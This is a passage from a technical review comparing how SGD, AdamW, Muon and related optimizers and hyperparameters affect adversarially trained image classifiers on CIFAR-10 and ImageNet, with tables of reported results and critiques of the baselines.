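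The set-up was also far from usual practice. Wang trained a small network from a PyTorch tutorial for 20 epochs without weight decay, with a default learning rate of 0.02 for all optimizers. The PGD attack took only two steps, each twice as large as the perturbation limit, so it was probably not much stronger than a single-step attack.

Wang's other results, however, suggest that momentum can improve robustness. Raising the momentum coefficient improved robustness on CIFAR-10, and so did raising the learning rate, up to a point. On MNIST, SGD with momentum exceeded 92% accuracy under attack after the first epoch, while plain SGD began at 18% and climbed slowly to 93%. The optimizers may have been at different stages of training, so the ten-point difference on CIFAR-10 is poor evidence that momentum harms robustness. It also isn't evidence about adversarial training.

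Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, also trained on unaltered images only. At a fixed learning rate of 0.01, raising momentum from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 improved clean accuracy and, in most cases, robustness. A larger effective learning rate might have the same effect on its own. When they instead kept the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant, momentum made no consistent difference. These studies give no good reason to expect momentum to change robustness once the learning rate is adjusted to suit it.

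### Batch size

Larger batches make gradients less noisy but mean fewer updates per epoch. In standard training, a common rule compensates by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Kamath and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed learning rate on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under the proportional rule, set to give a learning rate of 0.01 at a batch size of 64, robustness stayed roughly the same at all batch sizes. With a fixed learning rate, it usually fell as batches grew. One small network on Fashion-MNIST became more robust with larger batches even though its loss became sharper, another case in which greater robustness did not accompany a flatter loss.

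*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a modest benefit from larger batches in AT. Going from 128 to 512 images raised robust accuracy by 0.88 points. With additional unlabelled images, the largest batch tested, 1,024, was best by at least 0.66 points. The paper's scaling rule only doubled the learning rate between 128 and 512, so the larger batch did reduce the noise relative to the step. This agrees with Dabouei and colleagues' view that noise hurts AT, but larger batches also make batch normalization's averages more precise, which could produce the same gain.

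Much larger batches can reduce accuracy. In *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022) split AT of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet across many machines and increased the batch size with the number of machines. Ordinary AT then lost a large amount of both clean and robust accuracy. With M machines, the model gets M times fewer updates in the same number of epochs, so the loss can't be attributed to lower gradient noise alone.

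Their remedy sets the step size separately for each layer:

wₗ ← wₗ − η · min(‖wₗ‖, 10) · uₗ/‖uₗ‖

Here wₗ is the layer's weight vector and uₗ is the direction that an optimizer such as SGD or Adam proposes. Each layer moves by a fraction η of the length of its weight vector, unless that length exceeds 10. With this rule, large-batch AT matched or exceeded the robust accuracy of existing methods. Rescaling steps by gradient size is therefore compatible with robust training, at least when each layer has a single scale rather than one for each weight.

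### Learning rate and two kinds of attack

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied attackers who cannot see inside the network. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on substitute networks and hopes they also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker submits altered images to the target and learns from its outputs.

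They trained on unaltered images using SGD with momentum and used AT only as a rival defence. The transfer attack used ten substitute networks, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries per image. Both had an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. For a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows:

| Learning rate | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
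| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lower learning rates improved robustness to transfer attacks but reduced robustness to query attacks. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, though the effect on transfer attacks was smaller. Reducing weight decay or increasing the batch size also improved robustness to transfer attacks, especially in groups of networks trained on separate parts of the data.

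Zimmer and Karame explain the contrast by the smoothness of the loss as the image changes. Training at a low rate tends to end in a sharper minimum, and they found that the loss then also curves more with respect to the input. A query attack searches the target's own loss, and high curvature lets a smaller perturbation succeed. If the loss must rise by c to change the prediction, and its gradient at the image has length G, then the perturbation must have a length of at least

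c/G − 2Kc²/G³

where K is the largest curvature. For c = 1 and G = 2, this guarantee is 0.4 when K is 0.4 but only 0.2 when K is 1.2.

A transfer attack instead depends on the target and the substitutes having similar gradients. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, the median cosine similarity between the input gradients of a target and a substitute was about 0.25. At low learning rates it approached zero, so a perturbation that raised the substitute's loss had little effect on the target's.

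Their formal argument for transfer is weaker than this measurement. They state that their upper bound on the chance of transfer falls as the target's curvature rises, but in the formula, higher curvature raises the bound and only the lower gradient similarity can reduce it. They also trained all the substitutes with default settings, so a target trained at a low learning rate differed from the substitutes. An attacker who trained substitutes at a low rate might recover some of the lost success. In the query results, the lowest rates also reduced clean accuracy by up to 12 points, so undertraining could explain part of the decline.

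Adversarial training (AT) did better against both attacks. Zimmer and Karame's best single network from a search over all four settings had 87% clean accuracy, 51% under transfer attack and 30% under query attack. The AT network had 86%, 69% and 68%. The conflict between the two kinds of robustness is therefore a finding about standard training and is not a reason to lower the learning rate in AT.

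## 2021 to 2026: AdamW for vision transformers and large datasets

Most comparisons that favour SGD used convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Researchers usually train vision transformers (ViTs) with AdamW. Since 2021, they have also used AdamW to train highly robust networks, some of them convolutional, on ImageNet, a set of more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Adaptive methods can therefore give strong robustness, but few studies have trained the same network with SGD for comparison.

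### Why transformers usually train with adaptive methods

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. Its attention layers then combine information from all the patches. Each attention layer computes queries Q, keys K and values V from the patch vectors and outputs

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query vector. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of patches, and for each patch the softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. As Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal explain in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), large scores saturate the softmax and make its gradients very small.

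With only two patches, the attention weights are p and 1 − p. The derivative of p with respect to its score is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Gradients for the query and key parameters pass through the softmax, so they shrink about 25-fold over that range. Gradients for the value parameters bypass it, so a single layer can have both tiny and ordinary gradients.

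*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports that a transformer did poorly when adversarially trained with SGD, and gives uneven gradient sizes as one reason. An SGD learning rate low enough for the parameters with the largest gradients may leave those with the smallest almost unchanged. AdamW avoids this problem by rescaling the updates.

The overall size of the gradient can also make training fail. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, used SGD for AT of three transformers, and the gradient exploded at the start of training. Two of the networks, ViT-B and DeiT-S, never exceeded 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. With the norm of the whole gradient clipped to 1, they reached 48.3% and 47.3% under AutoAttack. Clipping this way leaves the ratios between the layers' gradients unchanged, so unbalanced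 gradients do not by themselves prevent SGD from training a robust transformer.

The networks also needed pre-training. Mo and colleagues started AT from weights pre-trained on ImageNet with standard training. From random weights, ViT-B reached only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images, and its test accuracy was about 20 points lower than with pre-training.

### Swapping SGD and AdamW within one recipe

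Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S, a small transformer, with a ResNet-50 of similar size. They trained both on ImageNet against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, using a one-step inner attack. DeiT-S used AdamW and strong data augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images. Training failed until they phased in the augmentation over the first ten epochs. DeiT-S then reached 40.3% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD.

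DeiT-S trained stably with the ResNet's recipe, which uses SGD with momentum, but its clean accuracy fell from 66.5% to 59.9% and its accuracy under PGD fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%. These drops don't isolate the optimizer's effect, because the new recipe also removed the strong augmentation and used a different learning-rate schedule. Bai and colleagues attributed the drops to both the optimizer and the missing augmentation.

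They also tried AdamW on ResNet-50, but training collapsed. They do not report the settings for that run. An unsuitable learning rate may have caused the collapse, since Pang and colleagues had trained smaller residual networks with AdamW without one. With SGD, replacing the ResNet's ReLU activation with the smoother GELU raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.4% to 35.5%, the same as DeiT-S. The activation function made a larger difference here than the optimizer did in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

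Mo and colleagues ran a cleaner test, training ViT-B and Swin-B, another transformer, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained for 40 epochs with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. SGD used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, and AdamW used 0.0005 and 0.3. They tried each optimizer with a cyclic schedule and a stepwise schedule, which cut the learning rate tenfold after 36 and 38 epochs. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

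| Optimizer and schedule | CIFAR-10, ViT-B | CIFAR-10, Swin-B | Imagenette, ViT-B | Imagenette, Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cyclic | 78.7 / 46.2 | 78.3 / 45.2 | 92.0 / 66.8 | 93.4 / 72.4 |
| AdamW, stepwise | 80.8 / 46.8 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 87.4 / 59.4 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| SGD, cyclic | 83.1 / 48.9 | 81.8 / 45.5 | 93.2 / 66.6 | 95.4 / 74.4 |
| SGD, stepwise | 83.2 / 49.1 | 83.4 / 46.9 | 93.4 / 67.0 | 96.4 / 74.6 |

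With each optimizer on its better schedule, SGD beat AdamW in all four cases, by 0.2 to 2.3 points under AutoAttack. The Imagenette results are less certain. Their accuracies are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test set of 500 images and a standard error of about two points.

Unequal weight decay probably does not explain SGD's lead here, though it might explain the lead in Pang and colleagues' results. At the initial learning rates, AdamW's decay shrinks the weights by 0.015% per step, and SGD's shrinks them by 0.01%, assuming the usual momentum of 0.9. With decay roughly matched, SGD's lead over AdamW is less than half as large as in Pang and colleagues' experiments. This is consistent with missing decay having caused part of their gap, although the architectures and pre-training also differ.

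The learning rate remains a possible explanation, because Mo and colleagues report only one value for each optimizer. With its better schedule, AdamW's clean accuracy was also 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than SGD's, which suggests that it trained the networks less well in general. Debenedetti and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for fine-tuning robust transformers on CIFAR images and chose 0.0002, less than half the value Mo and colleagues used for AdamW.

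AdamW was also much more sensitive than SGD to the learning rate schedule. The stepwise schedule, which keeps the learning rate at its highest value for 90% of training, made Swin-B collapse on both datasets and lowered ViT-B's score on Imagenette by 7.4 points. SGD's results under the two schedules never differed by more than 1.5 points. Pang and colleagues compared the optimizers only under a stepwise schedule, which may have put AdamW at a disadvantage there too. In 2026, Yan and colleagues again found that training with AdamW nearly collapsed on transformers that SGD could train.

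### ImageNet recipes built on AdamW

The main ImageNet recipes for AdamW raise the learning rate gradually at the start and then lower it along a cosine curve. The table gives the most robust network from each paper, with its accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. It also includes *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which applied AT to transformers and to ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network.

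| Recipe | Network | Peak learning rate | Weight decay | Warm-up | Starting weights | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S | 0.0005 | 0.05 | Learning rate, 5 epochs; augmentation, 10 | Random | 35.5% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | XCiT-L12 | 0.0005 per 512 images in the batch | 0.5 | Learning rate and ε, 10 epochs | Random | 47.6% |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | 0.001 | 0.05 | Learning rate, 20 epochs | Standard training on ImageNet | 56.3% |

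The networks in the table differ in size, so it can't be used to rank the recipes. DeiT-S allows a better comparison because all three papers trained it with AdamW. (Singh and colleagues call it ViT-S.) Its robust accuracy was 35.5% with the recipe of Bai and colleagues, 37.9% with that of Debenedetti and colleagues and 44.0% with that of Singh and colleagues. When Debenedetti and colleagues used the standard transformer recipe without changes, it reached only 32.7%. Changing the recipe while keeping the same optimizer can therefore change robust accuracy by more than 11 points.

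Debenedetti and colleagues measured the effect of each change on XCiT-S12, a transformer that applies attention across features instead of patches. The standard recipe gave 28.7% accuracy. Raising ε gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.7 points, weaker data augmentation added 9.4, and increasing the weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 added 3.0, bringing accuracy to 41.8%. A small ConvNeXt collapsed to 0.1% accuracy under the standard recipe but reached 44.4% with theirs.

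Singh and colleagues returned to strong augmentation but began adversarial training from a network already trained to classify clean images. For a small ConvNeXt, this starting point raised robust accuracy from 37.1% to 41.6%, adding strong augmentation raised it to 46.5%, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised it to 48.6%. Strong augmentation made training fail when the network started from random weights.

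Singh and colleagues also replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a few overlapping convolutions, known as a convolutional stem. With this change and a three-step inner attack, the small ConvNeXt reached 50.2%. They cite earlier work in which a convolutional stem made standard training of transformers less sensitive to the choice of optimizer. They used AdamW throughout, so it is unknown whether the stem would also help SGD in AT. The "optimizers" compared in their paper are two versions of the inner attack, PGD and APGD.

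The ConvNeXt results show that AdamW can also succeed outside transformers. ConvNeXt differs from the residual networks in the earlier comparisons in several ways, including its use of GELU and layer normalization, which rescales each example separately instead of using batch averages. No experiment has established which of these differences, if any, makes AdamW work better.

Mo and colleagues trained Swin-B on ImageNet with SGD, following their own recipe, and reached 38.6%. Singh and colleagues list two other Swin-B networks with 48.1% and 56.2%. The SGD result is lower, but the training recipes differ in too many ways to show that AdamW would have improved it.

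### Weight decay in the AdamW recipes

Debenedetti and colleagues raised the weight decay because Pang and colleagues had found it very important for robustness. At a learning rate of 0.0005, a decay of 0.5 shrinks the weights by 0.025% per step, which is half as much as in Pang and colleagues' SGD recipe and 5,000 times as much as in their AdamW runs. In tests of seven decay values on 100 ImageNet classes, 0.5 gave 42.0% robust accuracy under APGD-CE, and the other six gave 38.7% to 40.9%.

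Singh and colleagues found nearly the opposite:

| Weight decay | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 44.0% | 44.0% | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 47.2% | 47.5% | 27.5% |

One likely reason is that Singh and colleagues started from a pre-trained network. At their peak learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.5 would by itself halve every weight in about an epoch and a half, which could destroy much of what the network had learned. Heavy augmentation, which also limits overfitting, may matter too. Singh and colleagues kept it, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues had removed it and suspected that this was why strong decay helped them.

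The lowest weight decay, 0.005, would shrink the weights by only about a tenth over the 50 epochs of these runs, yet it lowered the results by at most 0.3 points. AdamW can therefore produce robust networks with very little weight decay when pre-training, augmentation and a large dataset are available. Pang and colleagues had none of these on CIFAR-10, and their results fell by almost six points when they reduced SGD's decay. A lack of weight decay may still explain part of AdamW's earlier deficit on CIFAR-10, but how much it matters depends on what else limits overfitting.

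### What a leaderboard can show

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In its CIFAR-10 table of 2 April 2026, a wide residual network, WRN-94-16, led with 73.7%. Each of the top ten entries was a wide residual network or included one. The highest transformer, XCiT-L12 by Debenedetti and colleagues, ranked 44th with 57.6%.

RobustBench does not list the optimizer used to train each network, so this may not support SGD, even though SGD is the usual choice for wide residual networks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench records each network's clean and robust accuracy, architecture, publication venue and year, and whether training used extra data.

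Even if the table listed optimizers, it could not isolate their effect. The leading network trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the original data. Two entries with the same WRN-70-16 architecture scored 70.7% and 57.1%, and only the first used synthetic images (50 million). That difference is more than twice the largest gap between optimizers in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Researchers also submit only their best networks, so the table would contain few pairs that differ only in optimizer.

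The ImageNet ranking also doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a large transformer, Swin-L, first. A small ConvNeXt from Singh and colleagues is 16th and a ViT-B from Mo and colleagues is 26th. Singh and colleagues used AdamW and Mo and colleagues recommend SGD, but their networks also differ in architecture and augmentation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes the records on CIFAR-10 to extra images and those on ImageNet to larger networks.

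### Language models

Language models are also transformers, and they are usually trained with AdamW, including in adversarial training. None of the studies described here compares AdamW with SGD for adversarial training of language models. The results for images may not carry over, because attacks on language models usually change the prompt text or the model's internal vectors, not pixel values.

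### Whether AdamW's results refute the case against it

Networks trained with adaptive methods can be robust. A ConvNeXt trained with AdamW reached 56.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, the best result in Singh and colleagues' comparison with earlier work.

The evidence does not rule out the weaker claim that SGD would give a more robust network under the same recipe. None of the leading AdamW recipes on ImageNet includes a run that changes only the optimizer. Bai and colleagues' comparison favoured AdamW, but it also changed the augmentation and the schedule. Mo and colleagues found an advantage for SGD of at most 2.3 points, on small datasets and with one learning rate for each optimizer.

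The large deficits of Adam and AdamW are therefore specific to certain training recipes, mainly ones that researchers had developed for SGD on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet comparison that tunes each optimizer separately is still missing. It could start from the recipe of Singh and colleagues, with gradient clipping added.

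## 2026: Muon compared with SGD and AdamW

SGD keeps the relative sizes of the entries in a gradient, and Adam largely evens them out. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the size of the update across the matrix's directions. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which describes a faster way to compute Muon's step, calls Muon the emerging choice for leading language models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.

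Yan and colleagues appear to be the first to test Muon as the outer optimizer in adversarial training, and no one seems to have replicated their results. On CIFAR-10, Muon usually beat AdamW and was competitive with SGD. But their SGD baseline is weak, so the comparison with SGD is much less certain than it looks from the numbers.

### How Muon updates a matrix

A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is its spectral norm. Every matrix M factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the singular values. Muon collects gradients G in a momentum matrix M and drops Σ from the update:

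M ← μM + G

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηUVᵀ

Here λ is the weight decay, in decoupled form. Computing U and V exactly is slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with the Newton-Schulz iteration. In the version that Yan and colleagues give, X starts as M divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The algorithm then repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Each repetition turns every singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. Values between 0 and 1 rise towards 1 without exceeding it.

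Suppose M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular values are 3 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). Dividing M by √10 gives the starting values in the table.

| Iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger singular value | 0.949 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Smaller singular value | 0.316 | 0.459 | 0.640 | 0.829 | 0.958 | 0.997 |

After five iterations, X is almost exactly the identity matrix. The three kinds of update treat the same M very differently:

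| Method | Rows of the update | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

Sign descent makes the entries equal but loses the weaker direction completely. Adam has a similar tendency in practice. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that Adam's updates often concentrate in a few directions, while Muon's never do.

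In a large layer, five iterations of this formula may not be enough to even out the singular values. If a matrix has 512 equal singular values, each starts at 0.044 and reaches only 0.33 after five iterations, and smaller values end up even lower. The usual version of Muon uses a fifth-degree polynomial that raises small values faster. Yan and colleagues do not state how many iterations they ran, so the singular values of their updates may have been only partly evened out.

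Muon also needs a second optimizer for parameters that are not matrices, such as biases. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SGD for these parameters and for the final classification layer in a residual network, and AdamW in a transformer. Yan and colleagues don't say which one they used.

### The spectral-norm ceiling

The main theoretical result of Yan and colleagues is a limit on how large Muon's weight matrices can become. Each step multiplies W by 1 − ηλ and then adds a matrix with a spectral norm of at most η. The spectral norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the spectral norms, so

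‖W_new‖₂ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖₂ + η

When the norm of W is 1/λ, weight decay reduces it by η and the update increases it by at most η. A norm that starts below 1/λ therefore stays below it.

The idea predates its use in AT. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) showed that Muon with decoupled weight decay implicitly solves a problem with a limit on the spectral norm, and Newhouse and colleagues credit Pethick and colleagues with the strict limit of 1/λ. The derivation doesn't depend on where the gradients come from, so the limit is the same in standard and adversarial training.

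With λ = 0.0005, the ceiling is 2,000. Yan and colleagues put it at about 2,200 to allow for errors in the Newton-Schulz iteration. They measured the largest spectral norm in three networks during AT with SGD, AdamW and Muon, and found values between about 1 and 55. The ceiling is at least 36 times the largest of these, so it could not have constrained any of the runs. Lowering it to the largest measured norm would require a weight decay of about 0.018.

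Muon could not have come close to the ceiling on the vision transformers. Yan and colleagues list an initial learning rate of 0.001 for these networks and cut it tenfold after one third and two thirds of the 100 epochs. The learning rates of all the steps add up to about 14.5, so no matrix's spectral norm could have grown by more than that over the run, even without weight decay.

Multiplying the layers' ceilings gives a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which could in principle guarantee robustness. But for a network with just two layers at the ceiling, the guarantee covers an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image only if the correct class's score leads by almost ten million. Yan and colleagues accept that the result describes stability during training and cannot certify robustness.

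Even bounds based on real weights can be extremely loose. Newhouse and colleagues trained a language model with limits on its weight matrices and matched the accuracy of an ordinary model. The computed Lipschitz bound was 10²⁶⁴, but the largest internal activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

AdamW limits a weight matrix's spectral norm, though more loosely than Muon does, whereas Yan and colleagues describe growth under AdamW as unlimited. AdamW keeps each weight below about 1/λ, so a 512 × 512 matrix has a spectral norm of at most 512/λ, or about a million, compared with Muon's ceiling of two thousand. This difference has little bearing on networks whose norms stay below 55.

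### Results on CIFAR-10

Yan and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10: PreActResNet-18, two wide residual networks and two vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L). They ran AT for 100 epochs in batches of 128, with ten steps of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD, as the inner attack. They trained each network against ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations alone, or against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 jointly, choosing one of the two at random for each batch. They also tested SAM, which computes each gradient at shifted weights, on two of the networks.

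For joint training, the table gives union accuracy, the share of test images the network classifies correctly under attacks in all the norms. For ℓ∞ training, it gives accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. Each cell shows the accuracy of the best checkpoint followed by that of the last, in percent.

| Network and training | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, joint | 40.4 / 35.1 | 36.5 / 32.4 | 39.3 / 37.8 | – |
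| PreActResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 45.8 / 41.7 | 39.6 / 38.6 | 43.9 / 43.7 | – |
| WRN-34-10, joint | 37.7 / 31.4 | 37.2 / 35.0 | 37.9 / 37.1 | 40.6 / 40.5 |
| WRN-34-10, ℓ∞ | 44.1 / 37.2 | 42.5 / 41.4 | 46.7 / 43.8 | 46.1 / 46.2 |
| WRN-34-20, joint | 36.5 / 33.3 | 34.7 / 34.6 | 39.2 / 11.1 | – |
| WRN-34-20, ℓ∞ | 41.1 / 39.2 | 42.6 / 40.9 | 46.6 / 46.8 | – |
| ViT-B, joint | 29.6 / 24.8 | 12.0 / 13.5 | 27.0 / 19.2 | 28.0 / 29.0 |
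| ViT-B, ℓ∞ | 31.0 / 26.2 | 12.1 / 12.9 | 30.4 / 19.9 | 28.1 / 28.5 |
| ViT-L, joint | 32.5 / 26.6 | 11.2 / 10.6 | 28.2 / 21.6 | – |
| ViT-L, ℓ∞ | 34.3 / 25.6 | 12.9 / 6.1 | 31.8 / 23.0 | – |

On PreActResNet-18, SGD had the best checkpoints and Muon had the best final networks. On the wide residual networks, Muon led SGD by 2.6 and 5.5 points after ℓ∞ training. After joint training on WRN-34-10, Muon led by only 0.2 points, and its clean accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 78.2% for SGD.

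After ℓ∞ training with AdamW, the best checkpoints of the two transformers classified only 18% and 17% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On ViT-L, Yan and colleagues lowered AdamW's learning rate to 0.00005 and raised its weight decay to 0.02, but this did little to stabilize training. SGD was the most robust of the three optimizers on both transformers, with Muon up to four points behind.

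SAM did better than Muon after joint training on both networks, and it hardly overfitted. On ViT-B, it scored 15 points higher than Muon under ℓ2 attack after ℓ2 training. SAM's extra gradient computation adds relatively little time in adversarial training because the inner attack already takes up most of the training time. Training WRN-34-10 against ℓ2 perturbations took 18.8 hours with SAM, 12% longer than the 16.8 hours with Muon. Muon's overhead is even smaller. On WRN-34-20, it added about 40 minutes to SGD's 52 hours, even though its steps require a lot of computation by the standards of ordinary training.

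### Late overfitting with Muon

Muon did not remove robust overfitting. On ViT-B with ℓ∞ training, its robust accuracy fell by more than ten points between the best and last checkpoints, about twice as much as SGD's. On PreActResNet-18, Muon's robust accuracy barely fell.

The worst decline came on WRN-34-20 after joint training, where union accuracy dropped from 39.2% to 11.1%. Almost all of this drop came from ℓ1 attacks, under which accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%, and accuracy under ℓ2 attack rose slightly. Ordinary robust overfitting is more gradual and would not normally affect mainly one of the two norms used in training. The inner attack may have stopped finding harmful ℓ1 perturbations late in the run, but Yan and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They recommend early stopping based on union accuracy.

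### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues had the resources for only one network, a ResNet-50 with joint training, which they tested on 2,000 images. SGD's best checkpoint had a union accuracy of 20.2%, Muon's 16.2% and AdamW's 2.5%. SGD also had the highest clean accuracy, 56.0% compared with 48.4% for Muon and 42.4% for AdamW.

SGD trained well at a learning rate of 1.0, whereas Muon and AdamW needed 0.0001. Yan and colleagues suspect that Muon needs more careful tuning at this scale and do not treat the result as final. The same caution applies to AdamW, since earlier recipes used it to train highly robust networks on ImageNet.

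### Spectral norms do not explain the ranking

After joint training on PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest spectral norms of the three optimizers but trailed SGD in robustness by 3.8 points. On WRN-34-10, another residual network, it had the largest norms but trailed by only 0.6 points. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if large spectral norms made networks less robust.

Batch normalization is one reason to expect a weak relationship, since it cancels the scale of most weight matrices in a residual network.

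Yan and colleagues propose that the balance among a layer's singular values matters more than their size. They measured each layer's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. In the example above, M has a condition number of 3. On PreActResNet-18, the average across layers stayed around 5 with Muon and was similar with SGD, but it rose to about 50 within the first 30 epochs with AdamW. Rescaling a matrix does not change its condition number, so batch normalization does not undermine this measure.

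The 2 × 2 example suggests how AdamW could produce such uneven matrices. Sign descent turned singular values of 3 and 1 into 2 and 0, so repeated updates of this kind would strengthen some directions and add little or nothing to others. Muon strengthens all directions equally. The example does not explain why SGD ends up with a condition number as low as Muon's even though its updates are also uneven.

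It is also unclear why a high condition number should reduce robustness. An attacker exploits the directions that a layer stretches most, so shrinking the smallest singular value raises the condition number without helping the attacker. Yan and colleagues suggest that balanced matrices help indirectly, by passing gradients back through the network more evenly and making AT more stable. AdamW's network did train worse overall, reaching 66.3% clean accuracy against 79.2% for SGD, but poor training could have caused both its high condition number and its low robustness.

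Results from standard training give the account mixed support. Ruan and colleagues calculated effective rank, a measure of how many directions a network's internal features use. For a small transformer, it averaged 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with AdamW. Muon's network was also the most accurate on corrupted images, as the account would predict, but AdamW's was more accurate than SGD's despite having less balanced features. This evidence is only suggestive, because it concerns features rather than weights and random corruption rather than attacks. Measuring condition numbers on WRN-34-10, where AdamW nearly matched SGD after joint training, would be a more direct test.

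### Faster progress per step

Another proposed advantage is that Muon makes more progress per step than SGD. Yan and colleagues base this conclusion on a proof that a small Muon step lowers the adversarial loss by about η times the sum of the gradient's singular values, apart from error terms.

Whether a Muon step lowers the loss more than an SGD step depends on how one measures the size of a step. In the 2 × 2 example, if M is the gradient, a Muon step lowers the loss by 4η to a first approximation. An SGD step lowers it by 3.3η if it has the same spectral norm as the Muon step, and by 4.5η if it has the same Euclidean length. This agrees with the theory of steepest descent, which implies that each method is best under its own norm.

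In practice, Muon started faster. On PreActResNet-18 with joint training, it reached a union accuracy of 40–44% after 10 to 15 epochs, when SGD was still at 25–35%. SGD caught up later, after large swings during the first 35 epochs. The swings ended around the first learning-rate cut, which suggests SGD's initial rate was too high.

### ℓ1 training does not favour AdamW

In linear models, sign descent finds the solution that best resists ℓ1 attacks, which suggests that AdamW might beat SGD under an ℓ1 threat model. The table gives accuracy under ℓ1 attack after ℓ1 adversarial training, for the best and last checkpoints.

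| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 53.1 / 53.2 | 49.6 / 49.7 | 51.7 / 57.6 |
| WRN-34-10 | 33.3 / 51.0 | 46.0 / 49.4 | 53.6 / 58.2 |
| WRN-34-20 | 37.7 / 54.5 | 47.4 / 50.3 | 60.2 / 60.0 |
| ViT-B | 45.3 / 43.1 | 15.9 / 15.7 | 40.9 / 34.8 |
| ViT-L | 18.6 / 28.2 | 14.8 / 13.0 | 39.8 / 39.1 |

At the best checkpoints, AdamW leads SGD by 13 and 10 points on the wide residual networks. But Yan and colleagues selected every checkpoint by its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, even when the network had trained only against ℓ1 perturbations. For SGD on WRN-34-10, the selected checkpoint had 47.6% clean accuracy, while the final one had 83.9%. The selected checkpoint was also almost 18 points less accurate than the final one under the attack used in training.

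SGD leads AdamW on all five networks at the last checkpoints, with no sign of the reversal that the linear theory predicts. Muon has the highest final accuracy on four of the five. The linear theory does not predict this, because a linear classifier for two classes has a single row of weights and therefore only one singular value. In that case, Muon only scales the gradient to a fixed length and moves in the same direction as SGD.

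The ImageNet results have the same problem with checkpoint selection. AdamW's selected checkpoint had a union accuracy of 2.5%, while its last had 6.4%. Muon's last checkpoint fell to 2.5%, so Muon outperforms AdamW on ImageNet only when the selected checkpoints are compared.

### How strong the baselines were

The SGD baseline on WRN-34-10 reaches 44.1%, far below the 52.2% that Pang and colleagues reported years earlier for SGD under AutoAttack, with the same architecture and perturbation limit. Muon's 46.7% is also well below that figure and almost equal to the 46.5% they obtained with Adam. Muon's 2.6-point lead over this SGD baseline is therefore weak evidence that it would beat a well-tuned SGD network.

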